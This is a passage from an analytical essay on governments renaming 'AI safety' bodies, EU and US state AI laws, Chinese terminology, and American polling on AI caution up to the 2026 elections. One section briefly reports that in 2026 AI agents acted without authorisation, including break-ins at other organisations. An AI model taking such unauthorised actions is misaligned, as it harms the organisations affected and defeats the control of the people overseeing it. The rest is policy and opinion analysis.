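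There was also a practical reason for the new name, which the British announcement does not mention. Two of the most important members no longer had "safety" in their titles, so the old name described the network badly. It had never fitted perfectly, because some governments had given the job to another kind of body. When the network launched in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) therefore described its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices". The members said then that they aimed "to advance AI safety", but the new name refers to their shared method and leaves out that purpose.

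The members' work changed less than the name. Before San Diego, they had run joint tests of models in different languages and of AI agents, looking for data leaks, fraud and cyber threats. Afterwards they met in India in February 2026 and published a document on where they agreed and disagreed about evaluation. They later met in Seoul to continue drawing up best practice, as the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes. All ten members, including the United States, appear to have stayed.

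On its page *About us*, Australia's AI Safety Institute defines "AI safety science" as the study of how to measure, understand and shape the behaviour of AI systems and their effects on the world. Most of that would fit under "measurement, evaluation and science", the words in the network's new name, so the definition strongly supports seeing the change as a relabelling. The new name does leave out shaping AI systems, which a government wary of regulation had most reason to omit. That omission matters because a group can measure a dangerous ability very well and do nothing to prevent the harm. But the network had never had the power to make companies change their models, so the change affected its aims more than its work.

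### "Safety and security" in European and American state law

The European Union has kept both words. Its AI Act of 2024 is meant to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Much of this language comes from consumer product law, so the frequent use of "safety" in the act is weak evidence of attitudes to frontier AI.

In July 2025, five months after Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models with a chapter called "Safety and Security". The chapter is for companies whose models are powerful enough to pose what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk. Companies that sign up to it have to examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary,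 but it gives a company a way to show that it meets binding duties in the act.

The four dangers closely match the British institute's research agenda. European officials class all of them under both "safety" and "security", which avoids the question of where misuse belongs.

American states also continued to legislate on safety after the federal executive had dropped the word. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before Trump's order to say "super intelligence". The act requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury. An engineer would call such access a security failure,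 so California, like Japan, treats security as part of safety.

New York used the word "safety" in the title of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, the same month the international network dropped the word. Hochul and Newsom are both Democrats, so the contrast with Washington may be mostly partisan, but it does show that "safety" was still usable in American politics.

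Californian legislators had become more careful about titles. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill whose title began with "Safe and Secure Innovation". The title of the law he signed a year later begins with "Transparency", and "safety" appears only in the definitions and duties. Although "safe" is gone from the title, the law placed duties on companies, which the vetoed bill never did.

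### China's single word for safety and security

The distinction British ministers drew in 2025 between safety and security is hard to express in Chinese, because the word *anquan* (安全) covers both. Literal translations of "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" would be identical, so a Chinese reader might not notice the change of name.

The ambiguity causes more trouble in translation into English, because the translator has to choose between "safety" and "security". China's regulators have published two versions of a framework whose English title is "AI Safety Governance Framework". *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, describes China's policy as balancing "development and safety". Other translators often render the same phrase as "development and security", which sounds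 more like a concern for the stability of the state. The choice of word could therefore affect whether English-speaking readers think China has taken up the cause that Britain and the United States dropped.

A report's list of risks shows more clearly than its title what the English word "safety" covers. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh credit China's initiatives with addressing the loss of control over the technology, which was among the concerns at Bletchley. Their report also discusses malicious use, cyber-attacks, faked images and weaknesses in supply chains, and it criticises foreign export controls, which few Western researchers would put under AI safety. The Chinese subject overlaps with the British and American one but covers a different range of issues.

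*此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"; Zhao, 2026) opens with the British renaming as an example of the difference between safety and security, which Chinese technical writing obscures by using *anquan* for both. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University's school of cyber science, wants engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security. *Anbao* already appears in phrases about protecting people and buildings, such as the name of a security arrangement between China's embassy and the police in Peru.

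Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker gets past the check on a software update and changes how sensitive the car's perception is. This breach of security makes the safety claim false. If the documents use *anquan* for both safety and security, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not how the company protects its updates.

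Zhao distinguishes safety from security with a rule of thumb from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. This rule divides the subject by the direction of harm, whereas Lin and colleagues divide it by intention. Under the rule, fraud committed with a chatbot is a matter of safety, because the harm goes from the system to the public. But Zhao's own table puts misuse under security, so people would still argue about where it belongs even if Chinese had two separate words.

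Zhao says the strongest objection is that the old usage is too well established to change. *Anquan* is in the titles of China's cybersecurity and data security laws and of many technical standards. Zhao would leave those unchanged and begin with new papers, textbooks and project documents, giving the official term first and the new one beside it. The proposal is personal and has no official standing. Even if engineers adopted it, government policy would probably keep using the single word.

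In 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, which the US government calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls an "AI Dialogue". The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and neither name includes "safety" or "security".

### Who led the change

A small number of people made the changes that drew attention. Ministers in London and Washington renamed two institutes, France and India chose the themes of their summits, and Britain then led the calls for the network's new name. No government in the table is known to have renamed its own institute. Australia's ministers could have picked any name in November 2025, and their choice of "safety" would be hard to explain if governments were generally moving away from the word.

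The other governments did accept the change when they acted together. All ten members of the network adopted its new title, including several whose own names contained "safety". They may have agreed with the British reasoning, or they may have thought the name a small concession for keeping the United States in the group. Kim Myuhng-joo said in 2025 that cooperation remained strong despite the changes in American policy, which suggests that members had at least worried about it. Joint names and declarations therefore tend to make the term's decline look larger than it is, since one or two powerful members can have a word removed that the rest would have kept.

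National names can mislead in the opposite way, because a government can easily keep "safety" in an institution's name while doing little about it, as South Korea's six evaluators and Australia's shelved guardrails show. Laws are better evidence than names, because when a legislature writes "safety" into a legal duty, it makes someone responsible for enforcing it. South Korea, California and New York have all passed such laws since the end of 2024, and Australia was preparing to do the same.

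Washington has had even less success exporting its newest term, "SI". In October 2026 South Korea's science minister used the term in parliament while describing American policy, and reporters asked whether his ministry would adopt it. An official told The Korea Times that the ministry had not even considered it (*Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI*, 2026).

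## Opinion polls, elections and public pressure

American polls do not support the explanation that governments dropped "AI safety" because voters had lost interest in it. Most Americans favoured a cautious approach to AI before either institute changed its name, and by 2026 they had become more pessimistic about the technology. There is much less evidence for Britain, where Peter Kyle said the new name matched what the public expected.

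### American opinion before and after the renamings

The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for more caution, surveyed 1,040 people in late June 2024. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported that 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording made caution easy to choose because it defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States.

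Support for restraint was lower on another question. Half of respondents wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful system, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements". Another 23 per cent wanted to build one as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. Republican voters were therefore open to limits on AI before Trump returned to office, at least when pollsters presented them as protection against enemies. Lutnick justified the American centre's tests in much the same way a year later.

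Quinnipiac University published *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 16 April, two months after the British renaming and seven weeks before the American one. Respondents thought that neither government nor business was doing enough about AI. This does not prove that they wanted more testing of frontier models, since the survey also covered jobs and schools, and some may have had those in mind. But the result does not suggest that voters wanted the government to do less.

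In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Americans were also using AI more, according to the pollster's own release, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The rise in pessimism came before companies disclosed that summer's break-ins by AI agents, and the disclosures don't seem to have added to it, since the figure was 53 per cent by September.

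In a survey described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 per cent of respondents said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view. In May 2026, a Fox News poll found that 40 per cent of registered voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and 37 per cent very urgent.

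### The different figures from September 2026

Journalists gave different figures for what looked like the same result in September 2026, partly because one university published two surveys on consecutive days. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a poll of registered voters released on 29 September, 71 per cent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), the pollster's analyst, Tim Malloy, described the choice as between a candidate who wants guardrails and would "slow it down a bit" and one who is "more go, go, go". This was his paraphrase, and respondents presumably heard more formal wording.

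The survey released the next day covered all adults and had no question about candidates. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that 81 per cent put safety ahead of innovation. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that 79 per cent thought AI safety more important than having frontier models, but did not name the poll. The 79 per cent figure may be the registered voters' answer to the same question. If so, the gap between 79 and 81 is too small to be meaningful, because the adult poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points. The 71 per cent figure measures something else and is probably lower because people choosing a candidate have other things to consider.

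Two more polls that month gave respondents a similar choice. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported on a Reuters/Ipsos survey, and the tables in *Trump and AI* (2026) give likely voters' answers to the other. The tables' description of the survey method closely matches the AI Policy Institute's wording for its own polls, so the institute may have commissioned that survey.

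| Date | People asked | Choice | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | A "careful controlled approach", or as fast as possible | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution | TIME |
| 15–16 September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | "Safety" or "innovation" | 76% safety, 12% innovation | *Trump and AI* |
| Ended 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the world | 73% safe development, 23% staying ahead | The Straits Times |
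| 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Safety or innovation first | 81% safety | Claims Journal |
| Released 29 September 2026 | Registered voters | A candidate for stricter guardrails, or one for faster development | 71% guardrails | Quinnipiac University |

Large majorities chose caution in every poll, although the wording and samples differed. But a forced choice can exaggerate the conflict. In the adult survey, 69 per cent also said that staying ahead of China was important. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults in which most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they wanted to slow its development. Few wanted to stop it completely. It is hard to do both unless China slows down too, but people answering a poll do not have to give up either aim.

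Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what people feared. Of the adults surveyed, 38 per cent were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. Asked to choose, 52 per cent were more worried that people would use AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent that autonomous AI agents would harm it. Ninety-one per cent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails. Eighty-six per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed.

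### The effect of wording

No published survey or experiment seems to have tested whether people respond differently to "AI safety" and "AI security". The *Trump and AI* question comes closest to testing the word "safety", because it offered it as an option with no explanation. Seventy-three per cent of Republicans chose it and 18 per cent chose "innovation". If the word had become a partisan insult among ordinary voters, as it had for some Republican politicians, the gap should have been much smaller. But "safety" appeals to people in almost any context, and respondents may have been thinking of anything from children's conversations with chatbots to human extinction.

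Support was lower, but still well above half, when pollsters described a specific power for the government. The AI Policy Institute found that 68 per cent of respondents would support a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. Neither the British nor the American institute has ever had the power to require such a review.

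The answers that pollsters offer can affect how far one party appears to lead on AI. When Quinnipiac University asked registered voters which party would do a better job on AI, 42 per cent named the Democrats and 29 per cent the Republicans. Only 13 per cent volunteered that there was no difference. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It found that 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans. The Democratic lead was therefore two points, compared with 13 in the Quinnipiac poll. The different samples may explain some of this gap, but many people who doubt both parties will still name one if they have to.

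An experiment could measure the effect of the institutes' names directly. Researchers would randomly give each respondent one of three names ("AI Safety Institute", "AI Security Institute" or "Center for AI Standards and Innovation") with an identical description of the work, then ask whether the government should fund it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ between two names, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need roughly

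$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people per name, where $p$ is the typical level of support. If support is around 75 per cent and the difference is five points, $n$ is about 1,180, so the three names would require more than 3,500 people.

If there was more support under the name "security", ministers would have had a democratic reason for the change. The change probably mattered more to politicians, companies and allied governments than to voters if support was the same under both names. A further question that left out the description could show which tasks people associate with each name.

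### Kyle's claim about what the public expected

Kyle cited no survey to support his claim of February 2025. He needed one that asked people what they expected an "AI Safety Institute" to do, and no British poll seems to have asked this. A general poll on whether Britons worry about AI or want it regulated would not settle the matter, because someone could want strict regulation and be happy with either name.

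If British opinion resembled American opinion, it would support only part of Kyle's claim. More Americans feared people who misuse AI than feared autonomous agents, which fits the British press release's emphasis on crime and hostile states. But a third were more worried about autonomous agents, and nearly three-quarters had some concern about human survival. A public with those views would also expect the institute to study loss of control, which the press release left out. These surveys are a poor guide to British opinion when Kyle spoke, because they took place in the United States 19 months later, after a summer of alarming news.

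### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

During 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents acted without authorisation, including break-ins at other organisations. In September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, put the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times. Dario Amodei promised to slow the development of Anthropic's most advanced models and called for stricter safeguards. Anthropic also listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in its share prospectus, Tom's Hardware reported.

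These warnings reached people who don't follow AI closely. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, wanted federal action.

Trump responded on 29 September by inviting company leaders to lunch at the White House, where they signed the voluntary accord. The companies promised to evaluate their own models, have them independently audited and give their boards a role in oversight, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Claims Journal describes these measures as a substitute for new federal rules. The measures partly overlap with the safety work that governments had encouraged since 2023.

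The accord is not legally binding. A company that skipped an audit would break a public promise, but the accord gives no agency the power to fine it or stop a release. It also falls well short of what people told pollsters they wanted. Most adults supported *requiring* companies to meet independent standards, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who would have to carry out the voluntary measures. The lunch, which lasted almost two hours, is good evidence that the subject had the president's attention, but it gave officials no new authority.

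A few days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group led from the White House with 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI. Its remit includes cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches. This overlaps a good deal with the work of the American centre, which already had too little money for its duties. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the group. The choice fits the administration's habit of treating dangerous models as a security matter.

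TechRadar saw the new group as an acknowledgement that federal policy could not rely only on voluntary promises, and thought a group with a short deadline might be better than a commission that reports years later on obsolete models. But the group's task is to make recommendations, so whether it strengthens oversight will depend on what Trump does with them. He had consistently opposed slowing AI development.

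The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the AP-NORC survey, in which 67 per cent disapproved of his handling of AI. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China. Keeping AI under human control is close to what specialists call preventing loss of control, so a danger that Lutnick left out of his list of "demonstrable risks" was among the public's main concerns.

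### The congressional elections of November 2026

AI was an issue in the elections of 3 November, but largely because of data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. These centres use a lot of electricity, and many people blame them for higher bills. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in August that 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49 per cent in the spring, the largest change on any AI question in its surveys. A Quinnipiac survey in late September, which asked a somewhat different question, found 72 per cent opposed.

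In Pennsylvania, both candidates for governor ran advertisements attacking each other's past support for data centres, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Governor Josh Shapiro, the Democratic candidate, boasted of the "strictest guardrails in the nation" for building them. Pollsters also used the word "guardrails" for rules on AI itself, so some of the 71 per cent who wanted candidates to support stricter AI guardrails may have been thinking of data centre construction near their homes. Others were probably worried about their jobs. The result is therefore weaker evidence of demand for testing frontier models than it appears.

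People may also agree with a poll question without basing their vote on the issue. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), based on a July survey of 3,554 adults, describes a campaign dominated by the economy. In the late September poll of registered voters, 16 per cent had no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 4 to 6 per cent on each of the other six issues. Many voters evidently had not connected AI with either party.

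The AI Policy Institute tried to show that AI guardrails mattered to voters in places where the issue could decide seats. For *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), it surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states in February and also polled ten congressional districts. Such a survey can show that a candidate could support guardrails without offending many people, but not that anyone would change their vote over them. The institute had an interest in persuading candidates that voters would.

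The Democrats won a majority that begins in January 2027. Their victory is weak evidence of voters' views on AI safety, because voters had preferred them on all seven issues in the September poll. They led by 13 points on AI, the same as on the cost of living, compared with 24 points on health care.

Two days after the election, the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The request shows that lobbyists still thought they could use the phrase "AI safety" with Democrats, but does not commit the new majority to anything. Zoe Lofgren's support for giving the American centre far more money is firmer evidence, though she is only one member and gave it before the election. Republicans such as Jay Obernolte also wanted a larger budget, so Congress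 might agree on money more easily than on binding rules, which Trump could veto.
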